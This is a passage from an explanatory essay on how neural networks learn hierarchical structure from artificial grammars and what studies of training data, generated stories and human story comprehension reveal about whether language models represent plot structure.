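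There is good evidence that networks use something like this grouping. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to identify the top symbol of a sentence, then swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the hidden layers changed. The deeper layers stopped changing in response to the swaps at about the training-set size where the network mastered the task. The researchers also built languages whose strings had no correlation with the top symbol. On these languages, deep networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible sentences. A hierarchy in the data is therefore not enough for learning, because the network also needs correlations it can detect.

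For stories, the equivalent of ignoring a synonym swap would be a hidden layer that computes the same thing whether a character is searching the reeds or queuing at a ministry, because both events have the same place in the order of the plot.

### How many sentences it takes

Suppose somebody labels each training sentence with its top symbol. A pair of letters at the bottom is connected to the label through *L* levels of random choices, and the strength of that connection shrinks roughly as *m*^(−*L*/2). The random error in a frequency that a learner estimates from *P* sentences shrinks as 1/√*P*. The connection emerges from the noise when *P* reaches about *m*^*L* for each class, so a task with *n* classes needs about

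*P* ≈ *n* *m*^*L*

sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how many examples deep convolutional networks (which slide the same small filters along the input) actually needed, and the results followed this formula closely. With 32 classes and *m* = 8, a language of depth 3 takes 16,384 labelled sentences and one of depth 5 takes about a million.

A next-token predictor gets no labels and has to work from the correlations between tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied a simplified version in which the network sees a whole sentence except its last token. To detect a correlation that passes through a symbol ℓ levels up, they calculate that it needs about

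*P* ≈ *v* *m*^(2ℓ−1)

sentences. The formula counts the random choices that separate the two tokens: *v* for their common ancestor, *m* for its production, and another *m* on each of the two branches at every level below. Each step up the tree therefore multiplies the data by *m*², or 64 in the example, where supervised learning pays only 8.

Korchinski and colleagues give a lower figure for networks that predict missing tokens, about *v* *m*^(*L*+1) for the whole tree. In their account, a network that has inferred the lower symbols in the context can correlate those symbols with the missing token. Unresolved choices then remain only in the token's own branch, and each further level multiplies the figure by *m*.

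| What the network learns from | Formula | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the top symbol | *n* *m*^*L* | 16,384 | 1 million |
| Tokens (Korchinski and colleagues) | *v* *m*^(*L*+1) | 131,072 | 8.4 million |
| Tokens (Cagnetta and Wyart) | *v* *m*^(2*L*−1) | 1 million | 4.3 billion |
| All possible sentences | | 67 million | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The two token formulas agree at depth 2 but differ by a factor of 512 at depth 5, and the evidence doesn't fully settle which is right. Cagnetta and Wyart's transformers improved in steps roughly where the pair's formula predicts, but the two researchers checked the dependence on *m* in detail only for the first two steps, and the formulas agree at the second. The network's design also matters. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) predicted that convolutional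 networks would improve faster with data than transformers on these languages, because repeated filters give convolutional networks access to stronger correlations. Their experiments confirmed the prediction.

Whichever formula holds, a model trained on next-token prediction learns the tree from the bottom up, with each higher level of categories requiring more text. When training uses labels instead, all levels become learnable at about the same amount of data. Cagnetta and Wyart confirmed the bottom-up order inside convolutional networks with two kinds of edit. They either replaced a hidden symbol with a different one, or kept the symbol and redrew everything beneath it. A layer that encodes only the symbol should respond to the first edit but not the second. The networks reached this state one level at a time, near the predicted training-set sizes. A story grammar would be many levels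 up the tree, above words, phrases and sentences, so on this theory it is among the last things a model would learn.

Much of the need for data comes from using tokens as the target. Korchinski and colleagues prove that an algorithm that predicts its own hidden categories, level after level, needs only about *v* *m*³ sentences at any depth, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, that is 16,384 sentences, even at depth 5. Two kinds of neural network came close to this number in their tests. A base model's training objective doesn't include predicting its own hidden categories.

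The theory also makes a prediction about real text that can be tested without knowing the text's tree. If the correlation between tokens fades with distance, a model trained on a given amount of data should be able to use only a limited stretch of context. Cagnetta and Wyart tested this on lines from Shakespeare and on Wikipedia articles, which they split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, the usable stretch grew roughly as *P*^(1/2.8), where *P* is the size of the training set, so a stretch ten times as long needs about 630 times as much data. This fits the slow improvement on long contexts that Scheibner and colleagues saw, but neither result shows that the text has a tree structure rather than some other kind.

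### What the hidden states hold, and for how long

Researchers looked for hidden symbols inside transformers before anyone worked out how much data it takes to learn them. In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, an early transformer design from OpenAI, on artificial context-free grammars. They found that a simple linear readout of the hidden states recovers each hidden symbol at the point where its stretch of text ends. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, count this among the evidence that transformers approximate the inside algorithm, a classic parsing method. The algorithm works from the bottom up and computes how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of a sentence.

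In 2024 Shai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with hidden Markov models. If a source has three hidden states, everything its past reveals about its future can be summarized by the probabilities of those states, which are together called the belief state. Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The point is at a corner when one state is certain and in the middle when all three are equally likely, and each new token moves it according to Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from a transformer's activations reproduces the arrangement of these points. A belief state can hold more information than is needed to predict the next token, since two hidden states may give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

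Later studies tracked hidden symbols through training and across layers, and found that networks infer them level by level, starting with the lowest. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, then asked how long a symbol stays in the hidden states after a network has inferred it. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on sentences from a random hierarchy model with 32 symbols per level, 8 productions per symbol and depth 5, until its loss reached the theoretical minimum. Each sentence has 32 tokens, and its tree has 63 nodes, including the tokens. They fitted the hidden state at every position and layer as a sum of vectors, one for the value of each node.

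In the lower layers, the result matches the theory almost exactly. At position 2, layer 1 replaces the second token with the parent of the first two. At position 4, layer 2 replaces the fourth token with the symbol above all four, and deeper layers keep that symbol through positions 5, 6 and 7, where it still helps to predict what comes next. At position 8, a symbol for the first eight tokens replaces it. So a symbol lasts for two positions if it is one level above the tokens, four if it is two levels above, and eight if it is three levels above. Layers and levels match less closely in layers 3 and 4, where some symbols appear a layer early or persist in weaker form.

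Cagnetta and Acevedo also used a simpler measure, a layer's autocorrelation, which is the average similarity between its hidden states a given distance apart. If a layer holds a symbol in the same direction for eight positions, hidden states within that stretch should resemble each other. In layer 4, the three symbols that should persist accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured similarity, depending on the distance. During training, similarity at longer distances appeared just as the network learned the corresponding level.

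A scheme like this would be useful for stories. In the tree for Mara's story, the goal is directly to the left of the attempt. A model that keeps a finished symbol while it writes the next part would hold "find the goat" throughout the attempt, including the episode with the boat. But in the artificial language, a stretch of four tokens always ends at a multiple of four, so the transformer can easily tell from the position alone when to drop a symbol. A model of stories would have to recognise that the goat has turned up.

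The autocorrelation can be measured in any model, so Cagnetta and Acevedo applied it to five open models of up to 9 billion parameters, using text from WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and The Pile (a mixed collection of English text). The true latent variables in natural text are unknown, so they used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins and counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. Features in deeper layers stayed active longer, although the trend levelled off or reversed slightly in the last quarter of the network. Within each model, layers with longer-lasting features tended to have higher autocorrelation. Shuffling the tokens' positions removed most of the growth in persistence, so the growth isn't just a result of deeper features being active more often.

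Part of the rise in autocorrelation with depth came from a component that stays constant throughout the passage. After the researchers subtracted it, the autocorrelation roughly levelled off in the second half of the network. A fixed property such as genre would produce a constant component, while a stage of a plot should begin and end within the passage. But the text's language or subject would also produce one, and the study did not identify what the persistent features represent.

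Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed individual features. Removing a long-lasting feature reduced the autocorrelation within the stretch where it was active by 3% to 13%, while removing a brief one reduced it by at most 0.7%. This confirms that the persistent features account for some of the similarity between hidden states, but deleting a direction that two hidden states share is almost bound to make them less similar. They did not measure whether the models' predictions got worse, so the experiment does not show what the models use the features for.

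### Sentences without a fixed layout

In the random hierarchy model, every sentence has the same tree shape, so a learner never has to work out where one part stops and the next begins. Parley and colleagues let each symbol expand into either two or three others, so the learner has to find these boundaries by parsing. The string *a b c* may come from one symbol with three children, or *a b* may belong to one symbol and *c* to the next. Similarly, in English, "the complex houses" could be a noun phrase or a subject and a verb.

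Their solution is again to look for correlations. Pairs that really are siblings correlate with the top symbol more strongly than pairs that just happen to be adjacent. The algorithm finds the two-part rules first, subtracts their contribution from the statistics of triples, and reads off the three-part rules from what remains. It then moves up a level. If *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part productions per symbol, and both kinds are equally likely, the data requirement for large vocabularies is about

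*P* ≈ 8^(*L*−1) *v* *m*₃ *m*₂^(*L*−1)

Each extra level multiplies it by 8*m*₂. Convolutional networks followed this scaling, even in languages so ambiguous that a perfect parser could not always identify the top symbol. Transformers followed it too, but the researchers tested them only on less ambiguous languages. All of these networks learned from labels, and Parley and colleagues leave the extension to next-token prediction for later work.

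For years the claim that deep networks learn such hierarchies efficiently rested on experiments and approximate arguments. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove it for one case, a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the sentence's label from a single short string of symbols. Synonyms imply the same label probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, and the next layer can treat them as one symbol. The proof shows that errors don't compound from layer to layer and that roughly *m*^*L* labelled sentences are enough, as the earlier experiments suggested.

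The network in the proof is given the tree's branching factor in advance, has layers that match the tree's levels, and trains on labels. Language models have none of these advantages. For transformers trained on next-token prediction, the evidence still comes from experiments and from calculations of when correlations become detectable.

### From artificial languages to plots

These experiments show that a network trained only on tokens can form categories that nobody labelled, then build further categories from them. The mechanism isn't specific to short strings. If attempts in stories tend to occur in similar contexts whatever they are about, a model could in principle group them the way it groups *x y* with *z x*.

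Actual stories don't have a fixed tree, though. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (*What's in a Tree?*, 2026) built a language model that combines the tokens in its context through a tree of learned hidden symbols, and trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. With up to about 8 tokens of context, it predicted as well as the best transformers. Beyond that it fell behind, and with 32 tokens its text was coherent only at the level of sentences. Das and colleagues note that better training methods might close the gap. Sentence 4 of Mara's story is longer than 8 tokens, so the tree model matched the best transformers only on stretches of text too short to contain a plot.

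A deeper difference is that parts of a story are never true synonyms. In the artificial languages, once you know the hidden symbol, you can learn nothing more about the rest of the sentence from its wording, whereas in a story you can learn a great deal. The search for the goat and the queue for the visa share almost no surrounding words. To group them, a model would have to separate an attempt's role in the story from its subject matter, and the random hierarchy model doesn't test that ability. Parley and colleagues suggest a future extension to attribute grammars, whose symbols carry extra properties. An attempt symbol with a slot for its goal would be much closer to Rumelhart's rules with their notes.

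By the formula that gives the lower token count, learning the depth-5 language takes 8.4 million sentences. The language has 256 top-level productions, so each appears about 33,000 times, always in a complete sentence. A large collection of fiction probably contains more than 33,000 attempts, but they aren't limited to eight standard forms. If an attempt could take a thousand forms, each unresolved level would multiply the data needed by a thousand. A model that already understands sentences has resolved many of the lower levels, which should help a lot, but nobody knows how many levels remain between a sentence and an episode.

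These languages largely lack nesting. In a story, an episode can contain another episode, but here each level has its own symbols, so a symbol can never contain another of its own kind. Parley and colleagues leave such recursive rules for future work. Even with recursive data, a network may not learn the recursive rule. Cagnetta and Wyart cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a tree grammar and a flat alternative, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the tree grammar. Stories that never nest more than three levels deep would also fit both a recursive grammar and a flat one.

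## What the training text contains and what stories the models write

Researchers wrote the grammars of the artificial languages first and generated the text from them. The training text of a real language model comes from millions of people who followed no common rules, so researchers have to measure what it contains, and until recently almost none had. Liu and colleagues noted early in 2026 that no study had yet examined how much narrative the data for pre-training contains. Pre-training is the next-token stage that produces a base model.

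### Narrative in the training text

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap a few months later in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They studied Dolma, an open collection of over three trillion tokens of mostly English text from web pages, news, books, encyclopedias and social media. They rated narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative, on twelve features instead of one scale. Five features concern characters: point of view, emotion, thought, conflict and changes in somebody's condition. Four concern the setting: concreteness, time, place and sensory detail. Three concern events: how densely they occur, how often two neighbouring events have a clear order in time, and how often one causes or enables the other.

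One of the researchers rated 400 passages by hand, and two other people rated some of them as a check. A language model then labelled passages in bulk, and the researchers trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels with less computation. The classifiers scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents.

Reddit and the old books of Project Gutenberg score high on point of view and conflict but lower on placing the reader in a definite time, while Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Pages about crime and law contain plenty of conflict but seldom follow anyone's point of view. Yet scores within an average source still vary 96% as much as they do across the whole sample. The figure is 92% within an average topic and 89% within an average format. A developer who adds more Reddit to the training data therefore can't be sure what kind of narrative the model will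 get.

The scores for characters cluster near the bottom of the five-point scale, even though about three quarters of the sample came from passages an earlier classifier had labeled probably narrative. Text in which somebody wants something and acts on it is presumably even rarer in the full collection. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, give a rough figure for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In its pre-training data, 33 million of the 3.89 billion documents are labeled "literature", which is less than 1% but still a lot of stories.

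Johnson and colleagues measured only some of the elements of a story grammar, though. Three sentences are usually too few for a whole episode. Their definition of an event also excludes anything negated, hypothetical or in the future. In Mara's story, the goat that "did not come home" is a negated event, and at first she only hopes to find it. The count would therefore miss both the initiating event and the goal, which drive the episode. The study also does not connect narrative content with what a trained model can do. Johnson and colleagues suggest training models on different mixtures of text to test for a link.

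### Rewriting a story about a dragon

Some of the most suggestive early evidence from the models' own stories is informal. In *the structuralist aesthetics of chatgpt* (2023), William Benzon, who writes about literature and computation, describes his first experiments. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, had written him a story about Princess Aurora, who has a beautiful singing voice. A dragon terrorises her kingdom and the knights can't defeat it, so Aurora travels to its lair and sings until it is calm. Benzon gave this story back to ChatGPT and asked for the same one with a different hero and any other changes that seemed necessary.

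Benzon took the method from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who compared hundreds of myths and explained each one as a systematic transformation of another. Lévi-Strauss had to infer the transformations from the finished myths, whereas Benzon could change one thing in a story and see what else changed with it.

| New hero | What else changed |
|---|---|
| Prince Henry the Eloquent | He calms the dragon by talking to it |
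| Prince William the Lazy | He stays in his castle and sends the knights, after giving them a potion against dragon fire |
| XP-708-DQ | The hero is a robot, and aliens in spaceships attack the galaxy |
| A giant chocolate milkshake | A heatwave melts the desserts, and ice cream and cakes replace the knights |
| The milkshake again, in a later run | A monster spoils everyone's mood, and the milkshake calms it by pouring syrup |

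William's version is the most interesting because ChatGPT kept the order of the parts and also repaired a dependence between them. In the original story the knights could not defeat the dragon, so if a lazy prince sends them anyway, something has to be different this time. ChatGPT added the potion, which Benzon's prompt did not mention. In Rumelhart's terms, the potion is a preaction that allows the main action.

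Other rewrites are less impressive. Benzon next asked for William's story with Princess Aurora the Swift as the hero. She summons the knights, as William did, but then kills the dragon herself while they only cheer. The knights seem to be left over from copying William's story, although Benzon wondered whether the public praise had a purpose.

He divided these hero stories into five parts: Donné (French for "given", the opening situation), Disturb, Plan, Enact and Celebrate. These parts match the older schemes fairly well. Donné is the setting, Disturb is the initiating event, Enact covers the attempt and its outcome, and Celebrate resembles Mandler and Johnson's ending.

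At first Benzon attributed this pattern to a story grammar inside ChatGPT, but he soon dropped the term. He argued that people designed the story grammars in older AI programs and imposed them from above, whereas a neural network has no higher level where anyone could have written rules. He preferred "story trajectory", a path through the space of the model's internal states that passes through five regions in order. Each region is defined by its relation to the other four rather than by a fixed location, so an iceberg or the Gobi Desert can serve as the Donné.

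This is a good reason to doubt that a model contains a separate module of explicit rules, but the model could still have learned rules. The transformers trained on artificial languages came to represent the hidden symbols even though nobody wrote the grammars into them. The idea of a trajectory is also hard to test. If a hidden state belongs to Disturb only because of its role in the story, any model that tells a hero story passes through Disturb, whatever happens inside the model.

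Benzon also suggested a simpler mechanism. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found components in transformers that they called induction heads. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and raises the probability of that token coming next. The researchers argued that induction heads can also complete looser patterns. Benzon thought that copying an example with one element replaced might be enough to produce his rewrites.

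If so, the rewrites are weak evidence that the models have stored a plot order, because every prompt contained a complete plot with its parts in order. Copying doesn't explain the matching changes as well, but a model could produce most of them from general information about eloquent princes, lazy princes and desserts.

The stories that ChatGPT told without a source text are more relevant to plot order. In a March 2023 comment under the blog post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* (2023), Benzon said he had collected over 300 stories. His *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story* reports that 19 of the 20 share one pattern. That regularity could come from a rule or from a template that ChatGPT often reuses. When Benzon entered the prompt "Tell me a story" three times in February 2023, two of the results were versions of Jack and the Beanstalk, which was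 surely in ChatGPT's training data. He also assumed that the fine-tuning that turned the underlying model into ChatGPT had affected its stories.

### Tidier than human fiction

A larger comparison with human writing followed in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4's stories with human-written film synopses. It examined the overall arc of each story (whether the hero's fortunes rise or fall, and when) and the position of turning points such as the major setback and the climax. GPT-4's stories were more uniformly positive and had less tension, and the setback and climax came too early. The paper suggested one possible explanation, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that pushes a model toward answers people rate highly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its pacing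 is mostly of historical interest.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used much newer models in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies and had a language model write a prompt that could have led to each one. They then gave every prompt to five assistants (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi). Including the originals, this produced 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words each.

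StoryScope compares how the stories are built, apart from how they are worded. A model converted 600 of them into structured outlines of characters, events, causes and time order. It then compared the outlines of stories that shared a prompt and proposed closed questions that might separate the sources, such as whether the ending results from the protagonist's choice or from outside events. The researchers merged near-duplicates and kept the remaining 304 questions as StoryScope's features. Another model answered all 304 for every story, and in a check of 240 answers it agreed well with human readers.

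| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choice brings about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

The AI stories also have tighter chains of cause and effect, while the human stories jump around more in time. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the 257 features that don't depend on style, and it separated human from AI stories with an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of 93.2%. When they edited 278 of Gemini's stories to remove clichés and purple prose, the classifier's score on Gemini's stories fell by only 1.6 points, so it was not relying only on overwrought sentences.

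These contrasts probably exaggerate how different the stories are overall, because the researchers looked for features that distinguish the sources. The human stories were also ones that editors had chosen to publish.

The shortage of subplots doesn't show that the assistants fail to nest one episode inside another. A subplot often runs alongside the main plot with its own characters, and an episode can contain another without having a subplot. The episode with the miller's boat, for example, probably wouldn't count as a subplot. The number of subplots also reflects the stories the assistants usually write when nobody asks for anything more complicated, and they may be able to write more complex ones if asked.

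### The lighthouse keeper

All five AI sources in StoryScope are released assistants, so post-training could have produced any of these habits. Hamilton and Mimno show that a habit can become strong without being common in the training text.

In one study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model each answered five plain requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words, which include names such as Elias and Elara and occupations such as clockmaker and librarian. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. 404 Media reported similar openings from Grok and DeepSeek.

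Hamilton and Mimno then searched for a source by comparing how often the words occur in the generated stories, in 2,700 recent English novels, and in the fiction within OLMo 3's pre-training and post-training data. The figures below are occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
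| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

A model that had only learned to match its training text should write about lighthouses roughly as often as people do. The generated stories average 640 words. If they used the word "lighthouse" at the rate the novels do, at most about one in 280 would contain it, but more than half do. People don't seem to write about lighthouses much more often when somebody asks them for a story. Hamilton and Mimno also checked a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts, and its rates resemble those in the novels.

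That points to post-training, and OLMo 3's post-training data is public. It contains 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 include at least one of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, to 8.0% in preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 10.9% in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno therefore consider preference data a likely source.

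The link to the post-training stories is fairly convincing for the names, which are much more common there than in novels. It is weaker for the lighthouse and its keeper. "Keeper" is rarer in the post-training stories than in the pre-training fiction, and even a share of 10.9% is far below 88.3%. Something in the training process must have amplified a small part of the data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, leaves lighthouse stories as the safe choice, but they did not test this.

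So the kind of story an assistant writes most often can be a poor guide to what it learned from next-token prediction. The same doubt applies to Benzon's celebrations and StoryScope's tidy resolutions, at least until someone compares them with stories from the corresponding base models.

But post-training probably didn't teach OLMo to tell stories from scratch, because its 78,958 post-training stories are few compared with the 33 million literary documents that came before them. Plausibly, pre-training gave the model the ability to tell many kinds of story and post-training narrowed down which ones it tells. If so, the basic coherence of an assistant's stories is better evidence of what next-token prediction teaches than their plots or endings are.

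### From the story back to the model

*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared the types of characters in human and AI stories and found that when a prompt specifies a genre, the AI's characters shift in much the same way as human authors' characters do. (More of the AI's characters are "closed", meaning that their own story is complete when the text ends.) Because the AI's characters change with the genre, its hidden states must also differ between genres in some way. But the prompt named the genre, so this result doesn't show that a model can recognise a tragedy, for example, from its plot.

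Finished stories also provide evidence about whether a model tracks state, mostly through their mistakes. If William had ridden out with his knights after the story put him in his castle, that would be evidence against state tracking. A consistent story is evidence for it, but weaker evidence when much of the text is copied from a source in the prompt.

If a model's stories put their parts in a regular order, the model could equally be following rules or reusing a few templates. If post-training narrows the range of stories a model writes, its plots will also look more regular, even if what it knows about plots hasn't changed. None of these studies tests nesting, in which characters leave one goal unfinished to pursue another. Testing it would require checking whether characters return to their unfinished goals in the right order.

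StoryScope's contrasts show that the regularity of a writer's stories is a misleading measure of the writer's knowledge. A story told from start to finish without a subplot, in which the protagonist makes a choice, acts on it and brings about the ending, is close to the kind of simple story that Rumelhart's rules describe. Judged by regularity, the assistants would have a better grasp of story grammar than the authors in the anthologies. But the human authors probably know the usual order and often choose to depart from it.

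A model can also represent more about a story than its output shows. Some models have hidden states that separate coherent from incoherent stories, even though these models do poorly when asked to rate the same stories.

More stories from a model won't show how it produces them, because different mechanisms can produce the same text. If a model writes that Mara takes the oars and goes on to search the reeds for a missing goat, it may have tracked her unfinished goal, recorded only that the goat was still missing, or adapted the parable of the lost sheep.

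## Comparing models with human readers

Psychologists have a similar problem with people. Someone who hears Mara's story and retells it with all its parts in order may be using rules about plots, or may just understand why a person who has lost a goat goes looking for it. If human readers don't need such rules, behaving like a human reader is not evidence that a model has them.

### What people remember

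Thorndyke (1977), in *Cognitive structures in comprehension and memory of narrative discourse*, tested his grammar by disrupting the structure of stories that fitted it. In one version the main goal came at the end instead of near the start, and in another it was missing. A third also lacked the links of time and cause, leaving a set of unconnected descriptions. The less structure a version had, the harder people found it to understand and the less of it they recalled.

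People also remembered the parts near the top of the story's tree better than the details further down. In Mara's story, they should remember the search for the goat better than the cheese. *Children's use of schemata in comprehension and recall of narrative texts* (Dent and Thorndyke, 1979) found the same pattern in children aged six to ten.

In his other experiment, Thorndyke gave people two stories in a row. They recalled the second story better if it had the same structure as the first but different content. Repeating the content in a new structure made recall worse, because the two stories interfered with each other.

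Mandler and Johnson found that people remembered the setting, beginning and outcome categories well but often left out reactions, and reported that their grammar could predict the pattern of omissions and errors. A later attempt to replicate this, *Schema utilization in readers of varying abilities*, found that the pattern also depends on how people receive the story and how well they read, so the grammar can't be the whole explanation.

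### Goals and causes without a grammar

In *An evaluation of story grammars*, Black and Wilensky (1979) rejected the whole approach, arguing that the rules exclude some real stories and admit texts that aren't stories. For instance, instructions for mending a bicycle tyre can have a goal, several attempts and an outcome.

Black and Wilensky also objected to the grammar's categories. A dictionary can list "goat" as a noun, but no list can identify "crossed the river" as an attempt, because that depends on what Mara wants and how crossing the river helps. A reader who knows this has already understood the story, so it's unclear what the grammar adds. They recommended a theory based on content instead.

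Frisch and Perlis replied in *A Re-Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981) that Black and Wilensky had got a point of formal language theory wrong, misapplied the theory to stories, and drawn conclusions about non-stories that did not follow. A defender could add that Rumelhart's grammar included goals and causes from the start, in its notes on what motivates and causes what. These replies weaken the criticism, but they don't show that readers use the rules. In *Story grammars versus story points* (1983), Wilensky proposed a rival theory based on the points that make a story worth telling, which he built into a computer program for understanding stories.

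Thorndyke's damaged stories can't show which side is right, because removing the goal from a story removes both a grammatical category and the reason for everything the characters do. A similar problem affects *Evaluating pre-primer basal readers using story grammar*, in which 96 first-graders recalled three schoolbook stories better when researchers rewrote them to follow a story grammar. The rewriting may well have made the characters' goals clearer too.

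Direct evidence shows that knowing a character's goals changes what readers remember. In *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, Owens, Bower and Black (1979) had people read about a character's rather dull activities. Some of the readers knew what she was worried about, such as an unwanted pregnancy, and they later misremembered many of these activities. Both groups read about the same activities, so the added motive must have caused the difference. Similarly, Bower and colleagues found that people remember a departure from a script better than its routine actions if the departure affects a goal.

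*What makes folk tales unique* tried to isolate the contribution of a story grammar. Putting scrambled sentences back in order usually helps people remember a text, but it doesn't help with folk tales, perhaps because readers organise those well anyway. This exception persisted whether a tale appeared as a fairy tale or as part of a newspaper article, and the researchers concluded that a story grammar does not explain it. That conclusion goes slightly too far, since a newspaper frame changes what readers expect but leaves the plot intact. Knowledge of causes did not seem to explain the exception either, because adding causal structure, familiar scripts or familiar content to other kinds of text did not produce the same effect.

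Thorndyke's repeated structures are probably the best evidence for a grammar here, because the second story had new content and therefore new goals. But overall, the case that people organise stories around goals and outcomes is much stronger than the case that they have a separate set of plot rules.

For models too, an effect that knowledge of goals can explain is not evidence for a grammar. Suppose deleting sentence 3, in which Mara wants to find her goat before dark, makes a model much worse at predicting her search. The model has evidently used her goal, but knowing that people look for things they have lost would be enough for that. A more interesting result would be if reading about the man with the expiring visa helped the model predict Mara's story more than reading a story with a different structure did. Even then, the model might be copying the pattern of the first story, as Benzon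 suspected ChatGPT did in its rewrites.

### Where one event ends

Readers and viewers divide stories into events, and the divisions affect memory. Boltz (1992), in *Temporal Accent Structure and the Remembering of Filmed Narratives*, placed commercial breaks in a film either between or within its main episodes. People who saw the breaks between episodes remembered the plot and the order of events better.

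According to event segmentation theory, people constantly predict what will happen next, and perceive a new event when their predictions start to fail. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so they are an obvious comparison. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, asked GPT-3 to copy three stories word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its line breaks with the moments when listeners had pressed a key, and averaged the listeners' responses to get a consensus.

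| Story | Words | Events in the human consensus | Events from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman" | 1,137 | 19 or 20, in two listenings | 23 |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 6,028 | 43 | 88 |
| "Tunnel Under the World" | 4,418 | 30 | 139 |

For "Pieman", GPT-3 and the human consensus differed at about a quarter of the sentence boundaries, significantly fewer than expected by chance. For "Tunnel Under the World", GPT-3 marked more events than any of the ten listeners, who each marked at most 133.

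On average, GPT-3's boundaries were closer to the consensus than those of individual listeners. Similarly, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* that 20 readers agreed more with GPT-4 and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, than with each other. People get distracted and interpret the instructions differently, so a program without those lapses can land near the average without any special insight into stories.

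Panela and colleagues gave readers chapters from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime* with the paragraph breaks removed. A model trained on the published book might have partly memorized where its paragraphs began, which could also have helped it.

Both studies used models that could follow written instructions, so they don't isolate next-token prediction. *Bayesian surprise predicts human event segmentation in story listening* comes closer because it took predictions directly from GPT-2, a base model, instead of asking it to mark events. At each word, the researchers computed surprisal, which is the model's prediction loss on that word, and Bayesian surprise, which is the divergence *D*(*Q*_new ‖ *Q*_old) between the model's predictions after the word and its predictions before it.

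Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, while Bayesian surprise measures how much the word changes the model's expectations about what follows. If Mara offers the miller a turnip instead of a cheese, the word is unexpected, but the bargain continues much as before. A more predictable word might change the model's expectations far more. In three stories, the event boundaries that listeners marked coincided with brief rises in Bayesian surprise but not in surprisal. Next-token prediction alone therefore produces a signal related to how people divide stories into events, but a change of place or topic could cause that signal even if the model has no categories such as attempt or outcome.

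Even if a model and human readers agreed on every boundary, this would not show whether they nested episodes in the same way. A reader might mark one boundary before the flood carries off Mara's footbridge and another after the miller hands over the oars. Those boundaries would be the same whether the reader saw getting the boat as an episode within the search or as one of three episodes in a row.

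### Surprise at events

A model's predictions can also show whether it expects the same events as a reader does. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, using two stories, "Paranoia" and "How to draw", which they divided into 61 and 36 events.

The researchers revealed each story to Llama-3.1-8B one word at a time. At each step, the model generated 30 continuations of 1, 10, 20 or 30 words, to sample the range of text it predicted. The researchers compared the model's hidden states for the generated text with those for the real text. A larger difference counted as greater "surprise", which they averaged over each event. Thirty people per story moved a slider to show how surprised they felt as they listened.

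| Story | Correlation with felt surprise, 1 word ahead | Correlation with felt surprise, 20 words ahead |
|---|---|---|
| "Paranoia" | 0.379 | 0.383 |
| "How to draw" | −0.462 | 0.689 |

In "How to draw", the one-word measure was lowest for the events that people found most surprising, while the 20-word measure matched their ratings fairly well. In "Paranoia", the measure's length made almost no difference.

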